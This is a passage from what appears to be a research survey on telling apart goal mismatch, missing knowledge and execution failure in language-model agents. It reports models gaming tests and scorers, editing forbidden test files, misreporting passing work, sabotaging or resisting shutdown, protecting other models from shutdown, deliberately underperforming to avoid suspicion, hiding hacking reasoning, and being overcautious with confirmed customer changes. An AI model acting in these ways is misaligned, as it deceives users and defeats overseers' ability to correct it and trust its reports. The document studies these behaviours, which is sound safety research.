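STOCKTAKE cannot show what goes wrong between naming a problem and ordering stock. Li and colleagues looked more closely at this step in systems that choose an action without writing anything. The facts in their main test did not always determine the right action, so they also generated 1,200 situations in which four facts determine it. Each situation has a history of events and an ordered list of four rules. The system must apply the first rule whose condition holds, or take a default action if none does. The history also establishes four facts that no rule mentions, each of which suggests a plausible but wrong action.

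JEV, a commercial model in this group, answered nearly all the questions about the relevant facts correctly. It chose the right action every time when it received only the facts, but its accuracy fell to 79% when it had to work from the history. Adding a list of the relevant facts to the history raised accuracy to 97%, while adding a list of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%. Since JEV could both read the facts and apply the rules, it had difficulty combining facts scattered through the history. Adding JEV's own answers to the factual questions also raised its accuracy to 97%, and a short program that applied the rules to those answers reached 99.6%.

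In 125 of its 251 errors, JEV skipped a rule in favour of a later one that also applied. In another 103 it acted on an irrelevant fact, and in the other 23 it took the default action too soon. It never applied a rule whose condition was false. Most errors by another system, Clef, came from acting on irrelevant facts. Removing those facts from the history raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points, to 92%, but JEV's by only 8 points. Two systems that make a similar number of errors after reading correctly may therefore need different remedies.

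In a simulated household, the harder part was often choosing the next sub-goal, such as fetching a pan or continuing to search for one. JEV identified the right sub-goal in 67% of situations. In 41% of its wrong choices, it answered every factual question correctly but named the wrong sub-goal. In another 37%, the cases that most resemble execution failures, it answered the factual and sub-goal questions correctly but still chose the wrong action. An agent that searches for a pan it has already seen may still be trying to complete the user's task, so a wrong sub-goal is not a goal mismatch.

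The results differ for GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before it answers. It chose correctly in 93% of the generated situations, and in most of its errors it had misread at least one relevant fact. In the household, it gave the benchmark's expected sub-goal only 35% of the time but chose a correct action 95% of the time, so it can evidently act well without that sub-goal.

Li and colleagues recalculated the best moves in a text-based cooking game. They found that when GPT-6.1 read every fact correctly but took an action marked wrong, that action was as good as the one marked right in 96% of cases. In the household setting, this was true in 34% of cases. The headline share of errors that follow correct reading is therefore least reliable for the strongest model.

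Li and colleagues take the task's goal as given, which matters for one of their results. In customer-service conversations, the right action was often to make a change that the customer had just confirmed. When such a change was called for, GPT-6.1 wrote back to the customer instead 17% of the time, compared with 3–7% for four other systems, and looked up the records again another 5% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to a preference for caution and count it as error. If GPT-6.1 gives more weight to avoiding unwanted changes than its designers intended, this is a mild goal mismatch, but they score it like a failure to combine facts. Comparing changes that are easy to undo with changes that are not could help distinguish the two, because caution about harm should matter less when a change is easy to undo.

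### Two steps in a poker decision

When an agent writes out its reasoning, researchers can check whether its conclusion follows from the reasoning and whether its action follows from the conclusion. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) applied both checks to language models playing Texas Hold'em poker. In the most detailed version, the agent wrote its estimated chance of winning, the pot odds, a rule and a decision, and then gave its action in a format the game could read.

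The pot odds are the cost of calling (paying to stay in the hand) divided by the pot plus that cost. With 15 chips in the pot and 10 to call, they are 10/25, or 0.40, so a player who calls breaks even by winning 40% of the time. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and call otherwise.

The agents nearly always did what they had decided. In three models, the action contradicted the stated decision 0.7–1.8% of the time. Wang also tried a program that guessed the decision from phrases such as "should raise" in the free text. The measured contradiction rate then rose to 22–26% for two of the models, mainly because the reasoning mentions several options before settling on one. A study that extracts decisions this way could report a large knowing-doing gap that consists mostly of extraction errors.

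*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) had already reported a knowing-doing gap in poker, using a language model to score how well actions matched the reasoning. Wang searched for phrases instead, so Wang's result does not refute the earlier one, but the result is a good reason to repeat the measurement with explicitly stated decisions.

The step from reasoning to conclusion was less reliable. About a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's errors came from misapplying a rule it had just written down, even though its numbers were roughly right. The rest came from poor estimates or from hands too close to call. The first version of Wang's paper put the share of errors from misapplied rules at 65%, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, the share was only 8%, and about half of its errors came from poor estimates.

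In one poker hand, Haiku estimated a 0.42 chance of winning against pot odds of 0.25. It correctly worked out that it should raise if its chance of winning was above 0.30, but then judged 0.42 "not significantly above" that threshold and called. The Gemma2 bandit response also went wrong at the comparison step, when it named a finite value as the highest after listing infinite ones.

Arithmetic errors should go in both directions, but 99.5% of Haiku's misapplications were too cautious. Telling it to apply the rule mechanically, without second thoughts about the hand, halved the rate of misapplications. These results fit more than one explanation. The prompts also described the agent as an expert player, so Haiku may have overruled a rule it judged too crude. Wang presents the rule as a fixed reference, not as perfect play. Haiku may instead have cared more about avoiding losses than about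 winning the most chips on average, which would be a goal mismatch. Or it may have tried to follow the rule and failed, which would be an execution failure. Raising the stakes while keeping the odds the same would help test for the goal mismatch, since an agent that wants to avoid losses should become more cautious when it has more to lose.

In another test, Wang found that putting a similar rule in the prompt did not reliably improve play. Wang takes this as a sign that Haiku knows the rule but has difficulty applying it. But that prompt required an immediate action with no written reasoning, so the result may not hold for an agent that can write out the calculation.

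Wang's two checks compare an agent with its own words, so they can find an inconsistency without assuming anything about the agent's goal, but they cannot identify the goal that produced the inconsistency. An agent that openly reasoned towards a wrong goal and then acted on its conclusion would pass both checks.

### Useful cues and irrelevant instructions

None of these designs shows whether an agent does work that nobody asked for. *No More, No Less* tests this with tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line problems. The researchers removed necessary information from each request and placed it where the agent would come across it, such as in a code comment or a program's output. Next to it, they put an irrelevant instruction, such as one to save the kernel version.

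Cue utilization, U, is how often an agent completes a task after seeing the cue, counting only tasks it could solve with the full request. Distraction resistance, R, is how often it sees the irrelevant instruction and does not carry it out. The task alignment score is T = U × R. These are the results for four of the ten agents:

| Agent | Original tasks solved | U | R | T |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
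| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 85% | 27% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 70% | 77% | 94% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53% | 75% | 12% | 9% |
| Qwen-3.6-35B | 31% | 72% | 52% | 37% |

GPT-5.5 was the best at solving tasks and using cues, but it also carried out most of the irrelevant instructions. Across all ten agents, the published scores for tasks solved and task alignment have a correlation of about 0.34. Without Claude Opus 4.7, the correlation is about −0.30, so the weak positive relation depends on a single agent.

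Further experiments on two open-weight models suggest why agents follow these instructions. MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of the instructions unrelated to its task but only 50% of those written to resemble part of it. Placing a useful cue next to an irrelevant instruction made the models 9–19 percentage points more likely to carry out the instruction. This pattern fits better with an agent that is trying to do the user's task but misjudges what belongs to it, and so would lack knowledge about the request. An agent whose goal was to follow every instruction should not be this selective. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both described saving the kernel version as part of the task, although the researchers did not run these experiments on them.

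Defences against planted instructions did not solve the problem. One filter reduced the share of irrelevant instructions that GPT-5.4 mini carried out from 65% to 3%, but the model's task success fell from 36% to 1% because the filter also removed the cues. Marking which text came from tools, or reminding the agent of the user's instructions, preserved more performance but prevented fewer unrequested actions. If agents had only failed to notice where the text came from, this information should have helped more.

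This design can detect when an agent departs from the user's goal, without assuming that the agent shares that goal. It cannot show whether the agent misunderstood the request or had a goal of its own. It would also miss an agent that ignored the planted instruction and solved the task for a different reason, such as to pass the final check by any available means.

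## What agents say about their own departures from the task

Reward hacking is scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for, as when an agent passes a task's final check by a route the task-setter did not intend. In an early example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the race. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that such an agent could not have known it was hacking, because it had no general knowledge of what people wanted from the game. Current language models can usually describe what the user wants, and some of their hacks take considerable skill. Missing knowledge and execution failure are therefore less likely explanations, which makes reward hacking the strongest candidate for goal mismatch in today's language-model agents. But much of the evidence that these agents know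 they are departing from what the user wants comes from what they write about their own conduct.

### What o3 answered about its own plan

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. A scorer timed the kernel and compared its output with a correct answer. o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the answer the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also switched off the synchronization the scorer needed to measure time, so the kernel appeared to run almost instantly. An agent trying to write an honest kernel would be unlikely to produce this code by accident.

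o3 hacked in only 0.7% of runs on one collection of METR's tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on another collection, where o3 could read the whole scoring function. METR notes that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. If it cheats there, it probably learned to do so in training, where cheating raised its reward.

After o3 wrote one such plan, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted. It may have misunderstood those requests or treated an unconventional solution as part of the challenge. METR considers this especially plausible in cybersecurity tasks, where the model is already expected to use hacking skills.

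Some cases are hard to classify even with the full transcript. In one programming task, agents often assumed the answers were stored nearby and wrote code to read them, although no answers were there. METR counted this as reward hacking. It left out another task in which models used forbidden operations, because the models might have forgotten the rule.

o3's ten answers came after the plan, so they do not show that it had reached the same judgment while planning. A model that reads its own plan and judges it is doing much the same as another model would do with the same text. One control would be to show the plan to a fresh copy of o3 as somebody else's work. If the fresh copy also answered "no" every time, the original answers would show that o3 can recognize cheating, but not that this recognition played any part in the plan.

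METR obtained some evidence of o3's reasoning before it acted. OpenAI ran METR's automated classifier on o3's private reasoning from past queries and shared 25 examples, including the 15 that scored highest. In the flagged examples, o3 reasoned explicitly about how to exploit the task. The hacks were therefore deliberate, but an agent can deliberately exploit a loophole that it thinks the rules allow.

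METR also tried telling o3 more plainly what the user wanted. On one optimization task, it added a sentence to the prompt and counted how often o3 planned a hack in its first response. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---:|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
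| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, chance could explain all the differences. If an agent had merely misunderstood what the user would accept, an instruction to use only intended methods should have helped, but there is no sign that it did. People who attempted METR's tasks also had a financial incentive to score well, and METR knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

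Newer models behave similarly. Rogero reports that in early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at one group of METR's tasks. In July, OpenAI agents that were apparently trying to cheat on a test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### Noticing a shortcut and judging it illegitimate

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a shortcut they were free to ignore. The agents built programs that predict a target from 50 numeric features, and tried to improve the programs' scores on a public test set. The researchers then scored the programs on a hidden test set where the shortcut did not work.

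In one of the three tasks, several rows of data came from the same source, such as one user or device. A row from source e had the target

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise},$$

where x holds the features, β is a fixed set of weights, and b_e is an offset that the features do not reveal. An honest program can learn β. A program that averages the training targets from each source also picks up b_e, which lowers its error on the public test because the same sources appear there. The hidden test uses new sources, so the averages are useless. Another task contained near-duplicates of the test rows, and in the third the labels were random, so no honest program could do better than chance.

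The agents hacked in 57.1% of runs, but the absence of hacking did not always reflect restraint. Kimi K2.5 logged no experiments in 99 of its 178 runs, and among all runs with at least one logged experiment, the hacking rate was 63.3%. In the task with random labels, agents also often read test labels that their instructions had told them not to read. The judges counted this as hacking only if the submitted program relied on those labels.

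To study awareness, the researchers took the 681 runs that two language-model judges had both labelled as hacking. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also one of the tested agents, then read what the agents had written and classified it. Six of the seven agents showed some awareness in 88.4–100% of their hacking runs. Kimi K2.5 showed none in 47.1% of its 34. The published categories separate several kinds of awareness:

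| Agent | Presented the shortcut as a success | Questioned its validity | Mentioned only overfitting or generalization | No awareness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31% | 20% | 47% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 35% | 22% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 19% | 25% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 1% | 9% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 0% | 21% | 47% |
| All seven agents | 43% | 17% | 33% | 7% |

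An agent in the "success" column, for example, had noticed that rows from one device appear in both files and that averaging them works well. It may have thought this was a good method. The basic instructions were to get the lowest possible error, and they did not forbid using each row's source. Prasad and colleagues conclude that agents often submitted exploits they recognized as invalid, but agents questioned the method's validity in only about one in six hacking runs.

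The hacking label does not require intent either. The judges also applied it to programs that contained no visible exploit but did much worse on the hidden test. A standard method that predicts from the most similar training rows would benefit from near-duplicates even if the agent had never noticed them.

Half of the runs give stronger evidence because they included a rule that named duplication and overlapping sources as invalid shortcuts and told agents not to submit a solution that depended on them. The hacking rate was 60.2% without the rule and fell only to 54.0% with it. Among 238 matched pairs of runs in which an agent hacked both with and without the rule, agents questioned their method's validity in 9.7% of the runs without the rule and 26.5% of the runs with it.

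An agent can describe a method as invalid and submit it anyway, even when a rule forbids submitting it. The agent may have cared more about the score than the rule, which would be a goal mismatch. Or it may have intended to follow the rule but failed to go back to a valid solution. Giving agents a single command that restores the last version they marked as valid could help distinguish these explanations, because an agent that had only failed to follow through should use it. Asking agents to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure did not help. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, agents hacked in 56% both with and without the labels.

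### Reasoning that precedes the act

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, looked at what agents wrote before submitting their work. Seven models attempted 20 short programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. In a temperature-conversion task, for example, a test expected 100°C to equal 210°F instead of 212°F. In the prompt, the researchers told agents to follow the specification, not to edit the tests, and that the task would be accepted when every test passed.

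Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of them. The other five models cheated in 467 of 600 runs, usually by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required. Two language models judged the reasoning and the final reports. The percentages below are shares of cheating runs and count only cases where both judges agreed.

| Model | Cheated (of 120 runs) | Recognized the conflict | Called its approach a hack or cheating | Explained the conflict clearly to the user |
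|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 31% | 18% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 35% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 42% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 57% | 84% |

Almost all the cheating agents had noticed the conflict, but only 34% called what they were doing a hack, hardcoding or cheating. The true figure may be higher, because GPT-5.6 and Gemini return only summaries of their reasoning. Many agents argued that the tests took priority. DeepSeek wrote in one run, "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them." That is a possible interpretation of conflicting instructions, but it does not excuse the 27 runs in which Qwen or DeepSeek edited the test file, which the prompt had explicitly forbidden.

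A few runs come closer to showing that the agent judged its action illegitimate and took it anyway. In a temperature-conversion run, GPT-5.6 considered returning a disguised number, "although that feels like cheating". It then reported that its code preserved the tests' "calibration expectation" and that all the tests passed. A user who read only the report would probably not realize that the conversion was wrong.

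Ozer and Nti had also asked each model what it would do in 200 workplace dilemmas. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 never chose the shortcut, yet they cheated in 86% and 69% of the coding runs, respectively. The dilemmas presented an honest option and a shortcut side by side, whereas a coding agent has to recognize for itself that a small change to its program is a shortcut, which may explain part of the difference. Whatever the cause, a model's answers about hypothetical cases are a poor guide to what it will do as an agent.

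Kimi K3 also shows that an agent can be open about cheating without cheating less. It explained the conflict clearly in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and often asked the user to correct the test. These explanations would have undermined any aim to deceive the user about its code. Perhaps it treated passing the tests as the immediate task and left the final decision to the user.

### Clarifying the instruction as a test

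An experimenter can test whether an agent misunderstood which instruction takes priority by stating the priority and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. This test became central to a dispute about models that interfered with their own shutdown.

In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that requesting the next problem would shut the machine down. The model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that it could continue. It sometimes did so even when its instructions said that such a message might appear and told it to comply.

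Researchers at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. They counted any action other than immediately requesting the next problem as non-compliance, even a harmless look at the files. Without a warning in the instructions, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown raised this to 84%. Compliance reached 100% with instructions that gave allowing the shutdown precedence over everything else and explained how to comply. It remained at 100% when the researchers added that a newer model would replace Gemini. o3 and o4-mini also stopped resisting under the clearer instructions.

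The Google DeepMind researchers concluded that the models were trying to finish the user's task and could not tell which instruction mattered more. Gemini's reasoning supports this, since in a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. All three models also complied when the shutdown request came after they had finished the problems.

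A strong drive to survive should have overridden clarified instructions, so full compliance is good evidence against such a drive. It does not rule out a weaker preference for staying on, one that clear instructions can outweigh, as the Google DeepMind researchers accept. They also warn that resistance could return in a different environment.

The Google DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's clarified instructions and confirmed that these were less effective than their own wording. According to TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, Grok 4 and o3 still resisted shutdown under Palisade's instructions, and resistance was more frequent when a model was told it would never run again. A clarification may fail because it is poorly worded, so failure with one wording is weak evidence that the agent has a conflicting goal.

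The two sides may disagree less than the headlines made it seem. A researcher involved in the original work has since said that both attribute the resistance largely to a drive to complete tasks, not to a general motive to survive. That drive could still be a goal mismatch, because an agent that understands the user wants it to stop, but continues because the task is unfinished, is putting completion ahead of the user's wishes.

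In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, the three models that cheated in the main experiment had a cheating rate of 67% when threatened with shutdown, compared with 68% without any pressure. The rate rose to 86% when the models were told that they had repeatedly failed. These comparisons were exploratory, but they give little support to the idea that the models cheated to avoid being switched off.

Fortune (2026) reported on later University of California research in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. They did this more when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns of protecting others, or might have a general aversion to causing harm. Self-preservation would not directly explain the behaviour. Telling the models explicitly that the shutdown takes precedence would help show whether they are overriding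 the user's wishes or misjudging them.

Ozer and Nti clarified the task by telling their coding agents that the specification took priority, that they should leave the contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting it was an acceptable outcome. With these clarifications, no model cheated in 280 runs, and the agents reported the conflict in 279 of them. The five models that had cheated without the clarifications were clearly capable of the intended behaviour. Shah and colleagues' provisional test of capability allows for some further training, but these models needed none.

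METR's short instructions had almost no effect on o3, and the rule in BAITBENCH had only a small one. The models, tasks and clarifications all differ from those in Ozer and Nti's experiment. "Do not cheat" leaves the agent to decide what counts as cheating, while Ozer and Nti told it exactly what to do. They also made a report acceptable, so an agent that mainly wanted its work accepted no longer had to pass every test. Their result is therefore compatible with either a misunderstanding or a goal of gaining acceptance. To separate these explanations, an experiment could state the same priority but warn that the user will reject any work that fails a test. An agent following the user's wishes should still report the conflict, while one pursuing acceptance should return to cheating.

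### Following the grader or the developer

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which the grader, meaning whatever process scores the model's output, approves of something different from what the developer wants. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A reward-seeking model and one that follows the developer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants.

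Simply telling the model what the grader prefers does not work well, because a capable model may doubt the statement or recognize the test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the user because it thought graders would reward this. It did the right thing, but its stated reason was the one the test was meant to detect.

The researchers trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other implied that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership values finishing the task. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The models were versions of o3 saved during capabilities training, without safety training, so the results do not describe the released model.

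A version from late in training broke its promise in 87% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and in 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A separate set of coding tests makes it less likely that the late version had just absorbed the documents better. During training, the models became more responsive to the grader's supposed preferences, while their response to differences between other parties, such as users and developers, changed little.

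This is better evidence of goal mismatch than an admission, because it shows that a belief about the grader changes what the model does. It does not show why the model favours the grader. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both motives.

They also cite two documents that Anthropic published in 2026 about its models. One reports that early training versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check and shaped their output to match. The other, the Claude Mythos system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), describes a model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

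In the Mythos case, the model gave its expectation that somebody would object as its reason for lowering its score, which ties the expectation to the action. An admission after the event would not have shown that link. The case also illustrates that models can underperform deliberately, so poor performance does not prove inability. A single episode cannot show how common the behaviour is, and a model can expect suspicion without accepting that the access was wrong.

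In some runs, Ozer and Nti told agents that a human would review every change to the files, which provides a rough check on how far the prospect of discovery affects behaviour. Kimi K3 cheated in 57 of 60 runs without this notice and 26 of 60 with it, and GPT-5.6's rate fell from 97% to 75%. The notice may have deterred these models, or they may have taken it as a sign that the user cared about honest changes. DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned detection in 53% of its cheating runs with the notice and 18% without it, but the notice hardly reduced its cheating. A thought can therefore appear in an agent's reasoning without having much influence on what it does.

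### Confessions and the faithfulness of stated reasoning

Reports from cheating agents are often incomplete, so OpenAI has trained models to confess. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model gives its main answer and then writes a separate confession, which is rewarded for honesty regardless of the answer's score. Otherwise, a model that admitted a hack could lose the reward it had gained by hacking, and training would discourage confession. The trained models rarely failed to confess when they had misbehaved.

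Researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes in answers to simple questions. The models also became more willing to admit hidden objectives in adversarial tests, which the training had not covered. This suggests that the habit of admitting mistakes can carry over to more serious cases.

A low rate of missed confessions does not show how often a model confesses to something it did not do. An agent's stated motive is also harder to check than its stated action. If an agent says it edited a test file because it cared more about the score than about the user, anyone can check the record for the edit, but the record may contain no evidence about the motive. Training can reward a plausible explanation of a real violation just as it rewards a true one.

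Answers to follow-up questions also depend on what came earlier in the conversation. Ozer and Nti gave models a questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later, and used the answers to calculate k, the rate at which a delayed reward loses value. Adding a sentence about being under pressure raised k 2.8-fold in a new conversation and 12.6-fold in one where the model had already answered the questionnaire once. The researchers think that models take a repeated question as a request for a different answer. Asking an agent whether its conduct was really what the user wanted may likewise suggest that the answer should be no.

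Reasoning from before the act avoids this problem but may still be unfaithful, meaning that it leaves out a consideration that influenced the action or includes one that did not. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least some cases they took such actions without mentioning the grader in their reasoning. Rogero cites a benchmark in which 72% of hacking episodes included an explicit rationale and 28% did not.

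Stated reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to complete the task. In a progress report, METR (2025) describes experiments in which models received clues to the answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect from the text that it had done so. A model that can use a clue without working anything out has less need to mention it. By the same logic, a hack that takes several steps, such as finding the scorer's stored answer, is likely to leave traces in the reasoning, while adding one special case to a short program may not.

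This advantage may disappear if developers penalize models for reasoning about hacks. METR warns that a model can then learn to hide its reasoning while continuing to hack, and cites experiments in which strong training pressure had this effect. It suggests fixing the loophole in the scoring instead. Once training has penalized such reasoning, its absence is only weak evidence that the model did not recognize the hack.

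## Reading beliefs and preferences from internal activations

An agent's stated reasoning can leave out what influenced its action, so researchers have also looked for beliefs and preferences in its activations. Beliefs are easier to find than preferences. In a maze, for example, researchers know where the agent is at every step and can train a probe to predict its position. They have no such labels for a language model's preferences. The CoinRun agent had a critic that estimated value, but a language model playing a game usually has no comparable component, so researchers have to infer its preferences from its choices.

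### Judging moves against the decoded map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model with published weights, moved through grids written out as text. The text showed the whole grid, including the model's position, and the model had to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes. Because a wrong move may come from a wrong goal or from a mistaken picture of the grid, the researchers decoded the model's picture and checked whether each move made sense given that picture.

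Their probe received the coordinates of one square and activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had started to reason. It predicted whether that square was a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. Repeating this for every square produced a decoded map. On 11 × 11 grids, a small neural network used as a probe labelled 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The maps were coarse, often marking several neighbouring squares as the goal or the agent and missing many walls. But even on the largest grids, the best guesses for the positions of the goal and the agent were each less than two steps off on average.

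| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid. For example, if the goal is to the agent's right but the decoded map places it below, moving down is a mistake on the true grid but optimal on the map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. These failures would count as missing knowledge.

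However, the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a baseline. In an open area, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random mistake will sometimes be optimal on a map that is off by a square or two. The share was 88.4% in fairly open grids and 37.4% in the densest mazes, where usually just one move is right.

On 7 × 7 grids, the true grid also explained the agent's moves better than the decoded map did. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 86.6% were right on the true grid. Combined with the table, this implies that about 8.6% of all moves were right only on the true grid, while 1.3% were right only on the decoded map. On 15 × 15 grids, both shares were about 13%. At least on small grids, then, the agent must have used information that the map lacked. It may have picked up some of this information while reasoning, since the map was decoded from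 activations before the reasoning and the agent moved after it.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the agent plans with several possible positions in mind. When they accepted several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did. But accepting more candidates also makes more moves count as optimal, regardless of what the agent believes.

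In another experiment, the researchers put a key in the grid but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few non-optimal moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this competes with the goal in the prompt. That would be a mild goal mismatch, like that of the agent that collected more keys than it had chests to open. However, the prompt also explained how keys open doors, so the model may have wrongly concluded that it needed the key. The map probe cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it has no label for keys and does not measure what the model believes a key is for.

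The accuracy of the maps the researchers decoded fell from about 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. But a probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. Longer plans were easier to decode before reasoning, when the probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases (guessing would achieve 0.1%). Map accuracy may have fallen without the model forgetting the grid, because the model could still look it up in the prompt and the probe read only the last few tokens.

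### Splitting regret into two parts

A decoded map can show whether a move suits the intended goal, but the agent may have other preferences. Okcu and colleagues estimated both beliefs and preferences for the same model in one fixed 9 × 9 grid, where the agent had to fetch a key and open a door to reach the goal. They recorded 3,194 decisions across 200 runs. The state s consists of the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, which gives 142 possible states.

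They trained a separate probe for each of these three facts, multiplied the predicted probabilities, and rescaled the products to sum to 1 across all possible states, which gave the decoded belief q(s). On states that the probes had not seen in training, accuracy for both the key and the door was 100% before reasoning and about 89% after it. The probe predicted the exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after it. Its top prediction was within one step of the true position in 95.5% of cases before reasoning and 60.8% after it.

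To estimate preferences, the researchers used inverse reinforcement learning with the usual assumption that the agent sometimes makes mistakes, but they valued each action only by the state it leads to. They modeled the probability of choosing action a in state s as P(a | s) ∝ exp(g(T(s, a))), where T(s, a) is the resulting state and g gives each state a value. They calculated g from the model's average activations in each state and adjusted it to make these probabilities match the agent's actions as closely as possible. They fitted g separately to the actions the model chose after reasoning and to those it gave when made to answer immediately, without reasoning.

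An agent that is unsure of its state has to choose by expected value. Under the decoded belief, the expected value of action a is

$$V(a)=\sum_s q(s)\,g(T(s,a)).$$

If the agent takes action $a_t$, its belief-action gap is

$$R=\max_a V(a)-V(a_t).$$

This is the value it loses by not taking the best action under its decoded belief. The value of perfect state information is

$$I=\sum_s q(s)\max_a g(T(s,a))-\max_a V(a),$$

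which is how much the agent could expect to gain by learning its state before choosing. The total, Δ = R + I, is the expected regret compared with an agent that knows the state and always chooses the move it values most.

For example, suppose the decoded belief gives a probability of 0.7 that the agent is at position A and 0.3 that it is at B, and that only two moves are worth considering:

| Move | Value if at A | Value if at B | Expected value |
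|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up | 4 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Right | 1 | 5 | 2.2 |

An agent that first learned its position would go up from A and right from B, for an expected value of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. So I is 4.3 − 2.8 = 1.5. If the agent goes right without knowing its position, R is 2.8 − 2.2 = 0.6, and its expected regret is 1.5 + 0.6 = 2.1. But if the agent is at B and knows it, going right is the best move, and R is positive only because the probe's estimate of the agent's belief is wrong.

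### Less precise beliefs, more consistent actions

Okcu and colleagues calculated these quantities for all decisions, for those where every probe was correct before and after reasoning, and for states the probes had not seen in training. Each entry gives the averages before and after reasoning.

| Decisions | Expected regret Δ | Belief-action gap R | Value of perfect information I |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
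| All 3,194 | 0.681 → 0.582 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 |
| 2,465 with all probes correct | 0.676 → 0.554 | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 |
| 762 in unseen states | 0.700 → 0.670 | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 |

In unseen states, reasoning hardly changed total expected regret because two larger changes nearly cancelled out. The R term fell by more than a third, which means the actions fitted the decoded beliefs better. The I term rose because the decoded beliefs had become less precise, which made knowing the true state more valuable. An evaluator who looked only at total regret might conclude that reasoning had done little.

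The researchers interpret this to mean that reasoning can make an agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs without giving it a clearer picture of its state. This is plausible, but the size of the fall in R is hard to interpret because the two columns of values come from separately fitted functions. If a function gives all states nearly the same value, R is small whatever the agent does. If every state had exactly the same value, R and I would both be zero even for an agent that moved at random.

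### What the belief-action gap can diagnose

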